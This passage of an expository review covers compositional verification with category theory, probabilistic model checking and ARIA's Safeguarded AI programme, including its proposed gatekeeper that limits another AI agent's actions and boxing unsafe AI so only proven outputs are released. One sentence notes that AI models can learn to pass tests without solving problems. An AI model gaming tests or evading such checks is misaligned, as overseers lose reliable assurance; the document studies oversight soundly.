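where M is the largest size of the input and κ₁, κ₂ and κ₃ are functions that start at 0 and increase without limit. The effect of the starting state fades, and what remains depends on the size of the input. In the version of X that changes continuously, dx/dt = a − 0.5x, we have

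|x(t)| ≤ |x(0)| e^(−t/2) + 2M.

If the input never exceeds 1, x ends up as close as we like to the range from −2 to 2, the range we certified earlier.

We can also show this kind of stability with a Lyapunov function. Let φ₁ = ½x². Its rate of change is x(a − 0.5x) = ax − ½x². Since ax is at most a² + ¼x², the rate is at most

a² − ½φ₁,

so φ₁ falls whenever it is greater than 2a². Capucci and Myers treat inequalities like this as certificates in which numbers replace true and false. The assumption becomes the quantity a², which limits how much the input can raise φ₁.

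To certify the cascade, we need a function that covers both machines. Let φ₂ = ½y². By the same reasoning, its rate of change is at most x² − ½φ₂, which equals 2φ₁ − ½φ₂. If we simply add φ₁ and φ₂, the rate of the sum is at most a² + 1.5φ₁ − ½φ₂, and this doesn't show that the sum ever falls. But if we give X more weight and use 8φ₁ + φ₂, the rate is at most

8a² − 2φ₁ − ½φ₂ ≤ 8a² − ¼(8φ₁ + φ₂).

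The cascade is therefore input-to-state stable. Capucci and Myers use a quantity they call slack to measure how much of each Lyapunov function's natural decrease the inputs and connections use up. If any decrease remains, the whole is stable. They describe this as a non-trivial check. In their rules, slacks add up even when machines run side by side without interacting. A system with many parts could therefore use up all the decrease even though every part is stable, unless the engineer finds better Lyapunov functions.

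### What is new in the categorical version

Control engineers have long tested feedback loops with the small-gain theorem, which generalizes the last section's calculation for the ring of X and Y. Under the theorem, a loop of stable systems is stable if the product of their long-run amplifications, or gains, is less than 1. For this ring, that means |g| < 0.25, which is essentially the condition we found with certificates when there was no outside input. Like the certificates, the small-gain theorem ignores the sign of g, so it can't be used to show that the system is stable at g = −0.3. The categorical version has no advantage for an engineer who only wants to analyse this loop.

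The paper contributes a rule for composing certificates and a rule for transferring them. Both apply to ordinary machines, machines with several possible next states, and differential equations. The paper also treats the certificate for a diagram as a separate object, so engineers can reuse it with any machines that meet the same assumptions and guarantees. Capucci and Myers say that others had already studied assume-guarantee reasoning for Moore machines, but to their knowledge not with categorical methods.

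The unification is incomplete, though. Differential equations didn't fit Capucci and Myers's general method for constructing certified machines, so they built that case separately. Their worked example, which composes two stable systems in sequence, recovers a result that Sontag had already published. The paper provides a unifying definition and theorems about transferring certificates, but it leaves practical implementations to future work, so there is no program whose performance can be compared with existing tools.

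### Model checking with string diagrams

Researchers in Japan and the Netherlands have built and measured such programs for a different kind of composition. They use Markov decision processes, where a decision-maker chooses an action in each state and the action determines the probabilities of the next states. A rule for choosing actions is called a scheduler. A model checker can compute the highest probability with which any scheduler reaches a given state, which is the worst case if that state is a crash. Standard checkers such as PRISM and Storm have to hold the whole model in memory, which becomes impractical beyond about 10⁸ states.

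In *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs*, Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues (2023) give each process entrances and exits. Joining two processes in sequence connects the exits of the first to the entrances of the second. A string diagram can then describe, for example, a robot that patrols the rooms of a building floor by floor.

The difficulty is that the best scheduler for a part depends on what comes after it. Suppose a room has two exits. One scheduler reaches them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.7, and another with 0.6 and 0.2. If the robot can reach its goal from the exits with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3, the schedulers succeed with probabilities

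- 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.37
- 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54

so the second is better. If the probabilities from the exits are 0.2 and 0.7 instead, the results are 0.53 and 0.26, and the first is better. Like a player in an open game, a room has no best choice without a context. The program therefore has to keep every scheduler that might be best in some context.

Watanabe and colleagues used category theory to work out what else to record. They wanted a functor from open processes to solutions, so the solutions had to form a category with the same ways of composing. Expected rewards alone did not. Suppose the robot gets through one room with probability 0.5 and has then earned 4 points, which contributes 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the expected reward. It gets through the next room with probability 0.8 and earns 5 points there, which contributes 4. It gets through both with probability 0.4 and has then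 earned 9 points, which contributes 3.6. We can't calculate this from 2 and 4 alone, but we can if we also know the probabilities:

0.5 × 4 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6.

### Running times

Watanabe and colleagues tested their program, CompMDP, on models they had designed. One model describes sending 50 batches of packets over a network, with only 2 to 5 different kinds of batch. The model checker PRISM needed about a minute to solve it, while CompMDP needed 1 to 3 seconds when it used PRISM to solve each kind of batch and then combined the results. But breaking a system into smaller parts is only useful up to a point. When CompMDP split the model down to individual states, it failed to finish in 20 minutes.

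Much of the time saved came from solving identical parts only once. When Watanabe and colleagues disguised some identical parts as different ones, doubling the apparent number of kinds, the running time roughly doubled. A programmer could reuse results this way without category theory, though a string diagram makes it easy to specify which parts are the same.

CompMDP also had to keep too many schedulers. Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs*, used test models with more than 10³² schedulers each. Instead of listing them, their program calculates upper and lower limits on the best trade-offs between a part's exits. They compared it with a version of Storm that analyses the whole model. The table shows some results for both programs:

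| Model | States | Standard checker | Compositional program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets, 2023 | 2.5 × 10⁵ | 65 s | 1 s |
| Patrol, 2023 | 10⁸ | over 20 min | 22 s |
| One-way grid with dice, 2024 | 5.4 × 10⁷ | 170 s | 7 s |
| One-way grid of big rooms, 2024 | 6.6 × 10⁸ | out of memory | 141 s |
| Two-way grid of small rooms, 2024 | 8.5 × 10⁵ | 19 s | over 15 min |
| Larger two-way grid, 2024 | 3.4 × 10⁶ | 145 s | over 15 min |

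The compositional program wins easily on large models with many repeated parts and few exits. It loses on the two-way grids because their rooms have more than three exits, so working out the trade-offs takes a lot of computation.

Loops can also magnify small errors. Suppose that on each pass through a loop, a robot reaches its goal with probability 0.001, fails with probability 0.009 and otherwise tries again. It eventually succeeds with probability 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. If the true probabilities per pass are 0.009 for success and 0.001 for failure, it eventually succeeds with probability 0.9, so errors of 0.008 in the probabilities for one part produce an error of 0.8 for the whole system.

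*Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) describes a later program that works backward from the goal, so it only has to find the best scheduler for the contexts that actually occur. The paper reports that no version of the program was best on every model. One version solved the two-way grids in 32 and 187 seconds, while Storm took 15 and 126 seconds. On another grid with 21 million states, the new program finished in 100 seconds, while Storm ran out of time and the earlier compositional method ran out of memory.

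The new method gives correct error limits if it finishes, but Watanabe and colleagues haven't proved that it always finishes. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, which can make the program up to 100 times slower. They mostly used rounded numbers instead and compared the results with exact answers where they could. This is reasonable for an experiment, but a safety certificate would need a guarantee that rounding hadn't changed the answer.

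van der Vegt, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs*, extend the approach to goals that a system must achieve again and again, such as a robot returning to its charger forever. It isn't enough for every room to have a scheduler that avoids getting stuck, because two rooms could keep sending the robot back and forth without it ever reaching the charger. This is the problem with circular promises described above. van der Vegt and colleagues solve it by recording which exits each scheduler can reach and whether it might visit the charger on the way. They prove that this is exactly the information needed. The number of possible sets of exits can grow exponentially, but their second algorithm avoids listing them all and runs in polynomial time.

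### How much category theory contributed

Category theory guided the choice of what the 2023 program records, and its general constructions supplied some of the laws for composing processes with loops. The resulting method also allows parts to have more than one exit, while an earlier method that didn't use category theory allowed only one in practice. However, Watanabe and colleagues compared the two methods only in words, and their running times don't show which is faster.

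Category theory was much less important in the next program. The January 2024 paper keeps the diagrams and the idea of composing solutions, but describes everything, including the proofs, "without any use of category theory". In its experiments, a version that calculates the trade-offs exactly, used as a stand-in for the 2023 method, wasn't competitive on any of the models. Category theory helped researchers find a good way to divide the problem, and ordinary methods from probabilistic model checking then made the approach work on much larger systems.

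These programs also can't yet check systems like the cascade with feedback, because they compose tasks that happen one after another, whereas X and Y run at the same time. The 2023 paper says that parts running in parallel would require recording much more than the probabilities of reaching each exit. An earlier assume-guarantee method that doesn't use category theory handles parallel parts, but people sometimes have to supply the assumptions themselves. Capucci and Myers have rules for machines that run together, but no software that applies them.

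### Learned controllers

Researchers have also built compositional guarantees for neural networks without category theory. In 2023, Đorđe Žikelić and colleagues published *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*. Their method splits a task into a graph of subtasks, each of which requires reaching one region while avoiding another. For each subtask, it trains one neural network to control the system and a second to serve as a certificate.

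The certificate is a supermartingale, the random-system counterpart of a Lyapunov function. Its value only has to fall on average, not at every step. The method uses this property to derive a lower bound on the probability of success. If three subtasks in a row each succeed with probability at least 0.95 from wherever the previous one ends, the whole task succeeds with probability at least 0.95³, or about 0.857. Žikelić and colleagues tested a prototype on a simulated robot that has to cross a nine-room building.

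This is closer to what a safety engineer would need for a learned controller than CompMDP, which requires a finite-state model and doesn't train anything. Both methods divide a task into stages and combine probabilities across them, but they solve different problems, so their running times can't be compared fairly. Capucci and Myers hope to extend their own theory to supermartingale certificates. If they succeed, they could test the extended theory by certifying two neural controllers that run at the same time and affect each other. A method that handles one subtask after another doesn't cover that case.

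## The Safeguarded AI programme: what it commissioned and how it changed

ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme, in 2024. David "davidad" Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. Myers, Capucci, Staton, Corfield and Master, whose work appears in earlier sections, all led theory projects in it. In the programme's first two years, ARIA cancelled its machine-learning strand, made cybersecurity the first application and appointed a new director. Most of the theory teams reportedly left the main project, but ARIA kept its plan to build a common modelling language based on category theory.

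### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding document, proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out how another AI agent's actions would affect the world and lets it act only within agreed limits. To build one, people would adapt the most capable AI models available for three jobs:

1. helping experts to write a world model and a specification
2. searching for a proof that a controller meets the specification, and producing a certificate
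3. training controllers that are easy to verify

A small, formally verified program would check the certificate, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it. For an electricity grid, the specification might limit the probability of a blackout, and the controller might be a small neural network that decides when to charge batteries. A more cautious backup controller would take over whenever the gatekeeper couldn't show that the main one was safe.

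The checker would reject false proofs, but the AI might fail to prove that a safe controller is safe. ARIA accepts this limitation in *Safeguarded AI*, its published answers to applicants, and hopes that better AI will make such failures rare enough for the method to be useful.

Dalrymple wanted to demonstrate the whole process in at least one narrow field by the end of the programme. Possible fields included electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks. The AI would have to outperform existing methods and cope better when things went wrong.

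### Why anyone would agree to use it

The demonstration was meant to change what governments and companies thought was possible. Dalrymple modelled their choice as a game in which two players each decide whether to use powerful AI only with quantitative safety guarantees. A player who accepts this restriction loses some of AI's benefits until the period of greatest danger is over. The loss depends on how long that period lasts and what share of the benefits the player can have in the meantime.

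He discounted future benefits at 5.33% a year and guessed that people currently expect the restriction to last 30 years and leave them 3% of the benefits. If the benefits would otherwise be the same every year, about 21% of their discounted value comes after year 30. The safe path therefore keeps about

0.21 + 0.03 × 0.79 = 0.23

of the total. If a successful programme convinced people that the restriction would last 13 years and leave them 6%, the safe path would keep

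0.51 + 0.06 × 0.49 = 0.54.

In Dalrymple's model, cooperation isn't worthwhile in the first case, but in the second it is an equilibrium, because each player does best by cooperating if the other does. These figures are guesses, but they show why he cared so much about speed. They also show that, even with correct mathematics, the plan would reduce the danger from AI only if the main developers agreed to it.

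### What ARIA asked the theorists for

ARIA began with theory because the other strands depended on it. Its April 2024 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, asked for languages in which people and AI systems could write world models, specifications, controllers and certificates. Researchers had to say how to build and store expressions in these languages and exactly what each expression means. The final product would be a single "dissertation-length definition" for the rest of the programme to use.

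The programme asked for languages that could cover differential equations, Petri nets, Markov decision processes, open games and even large language models. The languages also had to combine known and unknown probabilities, and handle neural networks with 100 million parameters without treating them as black boxes. A small change to a model was supposed to require only a small change to its certificate, as with the cascade in the last section.

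Dalrymple called the goal a meta-ontology. An ontology describes the kinds of things in the world and how they can be related, while a meta-ontology is a framework for writing such descriptions. Differential equations are one example of a meta-ontology. He thought no team could list everything relevant in advance, so the framework had to let people and AI systems keep adding to it.

ARIA welcomed approaches including string diagrams, functors and categorical systems theory, along with probabilistic programming and temporal logic, and said it was open to others. However, Dalrymple's chart of the programme gives category theory as the theory strand's method.

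Theory was a small part of the budget. The table combines figures from the theory call, an early version of the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, and a funding notice, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*:

| Strand | Planned funding |
|---|---|
| Theory, first year | up to £3.5 million |
| Theory, second year | £1.9 million |
| Software and user interfaces | £14.2 million |
| Social and institutional questions | £3.4 million |
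| Machine learning | £18 million |
| Applications, first phase | £5.4 million |

The two years of theory come to £5.4 million, about 9% of the £59 million.

### The Birmingham discussion

Before ARIA published the theory call, Dalrymple held two meetings to look for research problems. The *Programme Discussion Report* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes the second, held in Birmingham on 4 and 5 March 2024. Dalrymple wanted a group "centred in applied category theory", with links to formal verification, AI safety and machine learning. Participants suggested topics, voted on them with their eyes closed, and spent several hours on each winner. They looked for problems that one or a few students could solve in 3 to 24 months.

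One group discussed how to combine known and unknown probabilities, and considered giving each unknown choice a name. Staton also gave a short talk on the subject. He and Liell-Cock published a method based on naming unknown choices that year, so at least one of the Birmingham problems was as tractable as the participants hoped. Another group wanted to derive time from a more general idea of a system, which they thought would take three more person-years.

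Dalrymple thought the most useful result was an emerging consensus about how systems, specifications and certificates fit together. Systems would form one double category and specifications another, and both would get their meaning from something like spans. A span from A to B is a set S with one function from S to A and another from S to B.

For a lamp, A could be the positions of the switch, up and down, and B could be light and dark. S contains the four possible situations, since the bulb may work or be broken and the switch may be up or down. The two functions read off the switch position and whether there is light. Suppose the specification is "dark whenever the switch is down". It permits three combinations: up and light, up and dark, and down and dark. A certificate is a function that sends each of the lamp's situations to a permitted one with the same switch position and the same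 light:

| Lamp's situation | Permitted combination |
|---|---|
| Bulb works, switch up | up, light |
| Bulb works, switch down | down, dark |
| Bulb broken, switch up | up, dark |
| Bulb broken, switch down | down, dark |

If a short circuit could light the lamp with the switch down, there would be nowhere to send that situation, so the lamp would have no certificate.

In this example, the definition only restates the familiar requirement that everything a system can do must be permitted. It becomes more useful if certificates for a system's parts combine into a certificate for the whole, as Capucci and Myers later proved in their own framework. The consensus is weak evidence that category theory was the best choice, because Dalrymple had deliberately invited many people who already worked on it.

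### The 22 theory projects

ARIA had expected to fund 10 to 16 theory projects, but the list of teams in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* contains 22. If they had shared the full £3.5 million equally, each would have received about £159,000 for the first year. Going by ARIA's descriptions, the projects can be sorted roughly by how much they rely on category theory:

| Role of category theory | Number | Project leaders |
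|---|---|---|
| Main subject or method | 10 | Bonchi; Capucci; Corfield; Gambino; Hadzihasanovic; Master and Mihejevs; Myers; Sobocinski; Staton; Zanasi |
| One method among several, or work in closely related logic and type theory | 5 | Kammar; Kavvos; Komendantskaya and Atkey; Rajani and Orchard; Silva |
| Little or no visible role | 7 | Abate; Calinescu; Giacobbe; Gogioso; Kosoy; Rosas; Yoshida |

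The first group includes Myers's work on DOTS, the double operadic theory of systems described earlier. Capucci planned a logic for comparing the languages people use to specify systems. Master and Mihejevs planned a programming language that could express constructions such as functors directly.

The middle group is the hardest to classify. Silva's team, for example, planned to extend a logic for checking programs to programs that make random choices, and to study string diagrams. ARIA doesn't mention categories in its description of Kavvos's project, but the project concerns the meaning of modal logic, which category theorists also study.

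The last group shows that ARIA also funded researchers who were not category theorists. Giacobbe's team worked on supermartingale certificates, the kind that Žikelić and colleagues used for learned controllers. Yoshida's team worked on protocols that keep communicating components from misinterpreting each other's messages. Kosoy's team studied learning when the learner's hypotheses only partly describe the world.

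ARIA hoped that these projects would grow into a single solution. Teams had to attend quarterly workshops, and there was to be a confidential survey twice a year on how well they worked together. From the start, ARIA planned to make the second year, from September 2025 to September 2026, cheaper and more focused. It would then choose one lead author for the final definition.

DOTS was central before the second year began. In February 2025, *Safeguarding via category-theoretic systems theory* (Corfield, 2025) put it "at the centre of our approach". That month, in *Category Theorists in AI*, Baez (2025) joked or complained that applied category theorists were "flocking to AI, because that's where the money is".

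In August, 50 category theorists and software engineers met in Bristol. Baez, who chose not to join the programme, described the meeting in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025). He guessed that the programme used category theory because software based on general mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify. Capucci replied that much of the category theorists' work combined existing work, such as model checking, Baez's own work on composing systems, and program verification. He said the innovation was mostly in doing all of it at once. By this account, the programme's success depended heavily on integrating these parts.

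### The cancelled machine-learning strand

The £18 million machine-learning strand was supposed to go to a single non-profit organization. ARIA had planned to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. It cancelled the competition shortly before the proposals were due.

Dalrymple explains the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview published on 28 November 2025. Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, were consistent with this. He now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the skills that the strand was meant to develop. After he told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants, ARIA's chief technology officer raised the option of stopping immediately.

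His reasoning is more convincing for the first two of the gatekeeper's jobs than for the third. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make their models better at programming and mathematics, skills that also help with writing world models and finding proofs. They have less reason to train small controllers that are easy to verify. Some of ARIA's theory teams work on certificates for learned controllers, but they had much less money than the cancelled strand.

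ARIA decided to widen the toolkit instead. The original tools were for AI that controls physical systems such as power grids. The new ones would also help people verify software and hardware, and audit groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet-connected infrastructure.

He also saw the toolkit as a way to train AI. An AI model can learn to pass a programmer's tests without solving the problem, but a proof checker is much harder to cheat because it requires the program to be correct in every case. Companies could use ARIA's open-source tools to train models to write proofs, and those models would then make the tools more useful.

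### The smaller theory project

Baez reported a change to the theory strand a few days before the interview. In *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), which appeared on his blog Azimuth on or about 20 November, he wrote that Dalrymple had cut off all but a few teams from the main project. Those teams could now do whatever they wanted. Until then, Myers was supposed to integrate everyone's formalisms, which Baez called a huge job. The remaining work had three parts:

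- a "categorical core", software that lets people program with the concepts of category theory, which Baez thought Hadzihasanovic, Owen Lynch and two others would build
- DOTS, as the general framework for building systems from parts
- example applications, including Master's work on coloured Petri nets, whose tokens can carry data

Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to write a 300-page "thesis" on the whole system by September 2026.

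Baez had spoken to several people in the programme, and DOTS builds partly on his work. But he was not a member, and he apologised for any errors. ARIA's public pages don't confirm that most teams left the main project. In June 2026, the list in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* still included all 22, although Kavvos's project had a new title.

When ARIA later announced a change of director, it said there were "no changes" to contracts, funding or objectives in the toolkit strand, which includes theory. This is consistent with Baez's post. The first theory contracts were due to end in September 2025, before the post appeared, so ARIA could have funded fewer teams in the second year without changing any contract. ARIA's list also doesn't show which teams were still working on the final definition.

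The rest of Baez's account has better support. The July 2026 show notes for *Alignment with Awakening*, Cognitive Revolution's interview with Dalrymple, mentioned a thesis on mathematical world models that was hundreds of pages long and due in September. The planned reduction from £3.5 million to £1.9 million is also consistent with a smaller group. So the work probably narrowed as Baez described, but it is uncertain how many teams left and on what terms.

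### A new director and a new first application

In early 2026, ARIA abandoned the second phase of its original applications strand, which would have funded AI for physical systems. Existing projects could finish, and a few might get extensions. Cybersecurity became the main application. ARIA explains on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that it had originally assumed developers might not make dangerous, general-purpose AI openly available. This had proved wrong, so offering a safer form of access would no longer keep dangerous models out of people's hands.

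Dalrymple then became a technical advisor, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, replaced him as director. By July, he was mainly promoting a different approach to alignment, which relies on training AI systems to be wise. According to the AI-written introduction to his interview, he had concluded that an agreement to slow down AI was no longer viable once China set out to overcome the limits on its supply of advanced chips.

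That conclusion removes the main assumption of his 2024 game, in which the players could gain by accepting a shared restriction. It doesn't affect whether certificates for parts combine correctly. In the interview, Dalrymple still recommended using unsafe AI inside a secure container to produce software and small neural networks, then releasing only those that come with proofs.

### The 2026 thesis

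Ammann set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she says AI can now write software much faster than people can verify it, and the programme should use AI to close this gap. She expects an international agreement on gatekeepers to take too long, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. The £18 million from the machine-learning strand will pay for a larger toolkit and faster delivery. The programme ends in late 2027.

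The goals of the theory strand have hardly changed. Ammann still wants a meta-ontology that covers continuous and discrete systems, with both known and unknown probabilities. If anything, she is more explicit than ARIA's 2024 call about how to build it, saying that the programme is betting on "categorical and diagrammatic foundations". She argues that graphs, Petri nets, electronic circuits and the structures inside programming tools are all diagrams in the categorical sense, meaning objects related by definite rules. This common form, she says, lets one framework contain them all and makes compositional reasoning work.

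The first half of this claim is plausible. If a program stores a circuit and a Petri net in the same general form, programmers can write one set of tools to search, compare and merge both. But they could also do this with ordinary graphs or with Lean, the proof language that Omohundro recommended.

The second half needs more support, because drawing a system as a diagram doesn't guarantee that we can work out its behaviour from its parts, as the example of two fault detectors with a shared power supply showed. DOTS and the rules for composing certificates are meant to provide that guarantee, so Ammann's bet depends on how many realistic systems they can cover.

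### The comparison with Codd

Dalrymple, ARIA's theory call and Ammann all compare the goal to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, which became the basis of modern databases. Codd treated data as tables, and questions about data as operations that turn tables into other tables. These operations obey algebraic laws, which database programs use to answer questions with less computation.

Suppose a company has 50 departments and 1,000 employees, 20 of whom work in Leeds. We want a list of the Leeds employees with details of their departments. A simple program that first matches employees to departments may have to compare 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 pairs. If it first selects the Leeds employees, it has only 20 × 50 = 1,000 pairs to compare. By a law of Codd's algebra, both orders always give the same answer, so the program can use the faster one.

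In ARIA's toolkit, the rules for composing certificates could play a similar role. Ammann wants a database that accepts a change only if it comes with any proof it needs, and that doesn't recheck everything when someone adds a fact. If an AI agent modified one machine in a large model, the database could check that machine's new certificate without rechecking the others. This would save a great deal of work when thousands of agents are editing the same model.

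The comparison describes the programme's ambition but doesn't show that the programme will achieve it. Codd's tables have a fairly simple structure, whereas ARIA wants one framework for dozens of kinds of model, several kinds of uncertainty and many kinds of proof. Relational databases also succeeded because engineers built fast programs that ordinary companies could use. For that engineering work, Ammann names category theory as one of five sources of ideas, alongside distributed databases, version control, proof assistants and compilers. Much of a successful toolkit's speed could therefore come from the other four.

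### What cybersecurity can test

Ammann gives two reasons for starting with cybersecurity. AI is making attacks easier, and there is already evidence that formal verification works in this field. In an earlier US programme called HACMS, formally verified software running on real machines, including a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Formal verification used to take too much human work for large systems, and AI may greatly reduce that work.

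This is a sensible choice for a programme that must produce results by the end of 2027, but a poor test of the categorical approach. Engineers verified the HACMS software without a general theory for combining differential equations, Petri nets and unknown probabilities. Many security-critical programs can also be modelled as discrete systems with no random behaviour, for which good verification tools already exist. The categorical approach should have the biggest advantage when a model mixes several formalisms, as with a power grid, and Ammann leaves most such systems for later.

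An ARIA funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 sought teams to build verified security software and another team to attack it. ARIA now accepts further proposals at any time and reviews them every quarter, according to the latest version of its *Safeguarded AI* page. Teams will work in eight-week cycles and should know about security, formal methods and AI-assisted work, but ARIA doesn't ask for category theory. The page does not yet name the winners of the earlier call or mention a finished theory thesis.

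Work on the toolkit has made some progress. The notes to Dalrymple's interview describe Kolm, an early proof database designed to work with Lean, and say usable tools should be ready by the end of 2027. If security teams choose Kolm or the categorical core over the proof tools they already know, that will be useful evidence for the categorical approach. If they get good results with Lean alone, AI-assisted verification will have succeeded, but category theory will have contributed little to that success.

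### Two readings of the narrowing

One could read the smaller theory project as a sign that the theory failed to integrate. ARIA funded 22 teams, hoping they would arrive at a single solution and overcome the division of mathematical modelling into groups that don't understand each other's ideas. If Baez is right, ARIA then stopped trying to combine most of their formalisms and took the much easier route of relying on one framework, DOTS, which Myers had been developing before the programme began.

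The other reading is that ARIA was responding to faster progress in AI and was still betting on category theory. This is clearly true of the machine-learning strand, because Dalrymple gave his reasons and ARIA moved the money. It explains the theory teams less well, because ARIA was spending more on the toolkit at the time and could have kept more theorists. However, 22 teams wouldn't have agreed any sooner with more money, and a shorter deadline is a good reason to settle on one framework.

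ARIA's 2024 plan weakens both readings because it already included a cheaper second year, in which a few people would turn exploratory work into one definition. The programme would therefore have narrowed somewhat even if the theory had gone well and AI had progressed slowly. Baez's report that most teams were cut off suggests a more abrupt change than ARIA had described, but nobody has published evidence that ARIA tried to integrate the teams' formalisms and failed.

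The questions Dalrymple listed before the programme began are a better guide to what the theory achieved. Liell-Cock and Staton showed how to combine known and unknown probabilities in finite cases. Capucci and Myers showed how to get a proof for a whole system from proofs for its components, for several classes of system. None of the results described so far answers a third question, how to compose systems that drift, jitter and jump. The successes are partial and come from separate papers, and no one has yet shown their results working together on a single model.

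The categorical approach therefore survived the changes, but that doesn't mean it succeeded. The finished thesis should show how much integration there was. It would be a good sign if someone could use its languages to write one of Giacobbe's certificates for a learned controller, attach it to a model with named unknown probabilities, and get a guarantee for the combined system. If the thesis covers only systems that already fitted DOTS, most of the formalisms ARIA wanted to unite will still be separate.

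## The modelling software built on the theory

CatColab is a web application for building models. The Topos Institute announced it in *Introducing CatColab* (2024) and now develops it partly with money from Safeguarded AI. A user picks a modelling language, draws a model, joins it to other models and runs analyses such as simulations. In *CatColab* (2024), Evan Patterson said the program should be accessible to people with no training in category theory, or in mathematics generally. CatColab follows an older family of programs, AlgebraicJulia, which researchers have used mostly to model epidemics.

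### Drawing and joining models

One of CatColab's simplest languages is the causal loop diagram, in which arrows show whether one variable increases or decreases another. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) gives an example with two variables, Prey and Predator. A positive arrow runs from Prey to Predator because more prey can feed more predators, and a negative arrow runs back because more predators eat more prey.

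To model grass, rabbits and foxes, a user can import this small model twice, with rabbits as the predators of grass in one copy and the prey of foxes in the other. CatColab joins the two copies at the variable they share, which is rabbits. In the combined model, foxes reduce rabbits and rabbits reduce grass, so more foxes should mean more grass.

Version 0.6 can also draw a wiring diagram showing how a model is built from its parts (Topos Institute, *CatColab v0.6*, 2026).

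CatColab offers three analyses for Petri nets. It can treat quantities as continuous and solve differential equations, simulate random events one at a time, or check whether the system can reach a given state. A user could therefore draw one Petri net of an epidemic and use it to find out how the disease would spread in a large population, how often it dies out by chance in a small one, and whether a particular number of people can ever be ill at once.

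### How CatColab specifies a language

In CatColab, a modelling language is itself a mathematical object, called a double theory. It lists the kinds of object and arrow that a model may contain and says how the kinds of arrow combine. The theory for causal loop diagrams has one kind of object, the variable, and two kinds of arrow, positive and negative. Its main rule is

negative ; negative = positive,

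which is the rule we used to get from foxes to grass. CatColab's own documentation describes the program as an editor for categorical structures, because every model in it is a model of some double theory. One language, "Informal", has no objects or arrows at all, so a document in it can contain only text. A new model started in this language in the version that Topos Institute's *CatColab 0.2* (2025) describes.

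With this design, programmers can write the code for editing, storing and checking models once, and then add a language by describing its theory. But some features still take extra work for the more complicated theories. In January 2026, users could import one model into another only in the simpler languages. The developers added this feature for Petri nets in the next version and for stock and flow diagrams in June.

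CatColab and DOTS both use double categories, but CatColab does not implement DOTS. *Double Categories of Open Systems* (2025) points out that CatColab uses double categories to specify languages, not to describe how open systems connect. The paper mentions ARIA's programme as a possible source of software for describing those connections.

### From a diagram to a simulation

A stock and flow diagram shows amounts of something and how they move. Baez, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Modeling with Stock and Flow Diagrams*, explain how StockFlow, one of the AlgebraicJulia packages, turns such a diagram into a simulation. They specify the language as a category with three objects, Stock, Flow and Link, and four arrows:

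- up and down, from Flow to Stock, for the stock that a flow leaves and the one it enters
- source, from Link to Stock, and target, from Link to Flow, for the stocks that affect each flow's rate

A diagram, like the company database in the first section, is a functor from this category to finite sets. The programmer writes the category in a few lines of code, and one more line generates a data type for storing diagrams.

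Take the SIR model of an epidemic again, now with 1,000 people and a stock for each of S, I and R. The modeller also has to give a rate for each flow:

| Flow | Leaves | Enters | Links from | People per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | S | I | S and I | 0.3 × S × I / 1,000 |
| Recovery | I | R | I | 0.1 × I |

A second functor turns the diagram into differential equations. For each stock, it adds the flows that enter and subtracts those that leave:

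- dS/dt = −0.3SI/1,000
- dI/dt = 0.3SI/1,000 − 0.1I
- dR/dt = 0.1I

If 990 people are susceptible and 10 are infected, infection moves 2.97 people a day and recovery moves 1. After a one-day step, S = 987.03, I = 11.97 and R = 1. After a second step, they are about 983.5, 14.3 and 2.2. The total stays at 1,000 because each flow adds to one stock exactly what it removes from another. A real simulator takes smaller steps and uses more accurate methods.

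Baez and colleagues prove that this translation preserves composition. We get the same equations whether we join two diagrams at a shared stock and then write the equations, or write the equations for each diagram first and then add the two rates of change for that stock.

They use this to build a COVID-19 model with nine stocks from three smaller ones, which cover illness and hospital treatment, vaccination, and infection without symptoms. All three include E, the people who have been exposed but aren't yet infectious. Its equation in the combined model is

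dE/dt = (βSI/N − r_i E) + (β(1 − e_p)IV_P/N + β(1 − e_f)IV_F/N) − r_ia E.

The first bracket comes from the illness model, where susceptible people catch the disease and later develop symptoms. The second comes from the vaccination model, where partly and fully vaccinated people (V_P and V_F) can still catch the disease. The last term represents the people who become infectious without symptoms. A team could replace the vaccination model without changing the other two.

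The software doesn't enforce every condition in the mathematics. A flow's rate is supposed to depend only on the stocks linked to it, but Baez and colleagues say their software could not yet express this. A modeller could therefore write a recovery rate that depends on S without drawing the link, which would make the diagram misleading.

### Who used AlgebraicJulia

AlgebraicJulia began with Catlab, a general package for computing with categories that James Fairbanks and Patterson were developing when the pandemic started. According to *Double Categories of Open Systems*, their team soon used it with Petri nets to recreate part of the UK's main COVID model. This attracted Nathaniel Osgood and Xiaoyan Li, epidemiologists who helped run COVID modelling in Canada. They told the team that people in public health use stock and flow diagrams more than Petri nets.

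Osgood and Li then helped write the StockFlow paper, so the package reflects what epidemiologists want, but the pair's involvement doesn't show that others would choose it. Canadian health agencies relied on a version of the COVID model for daily and weekly reports, but the one in StockFlow is a simplified reconstruction. A later tool, ModelCollab, lets several people edit diagrams together in a web browser, and *Compositional System Dynamics* (2025) presents it as a way to support modelling by teams.

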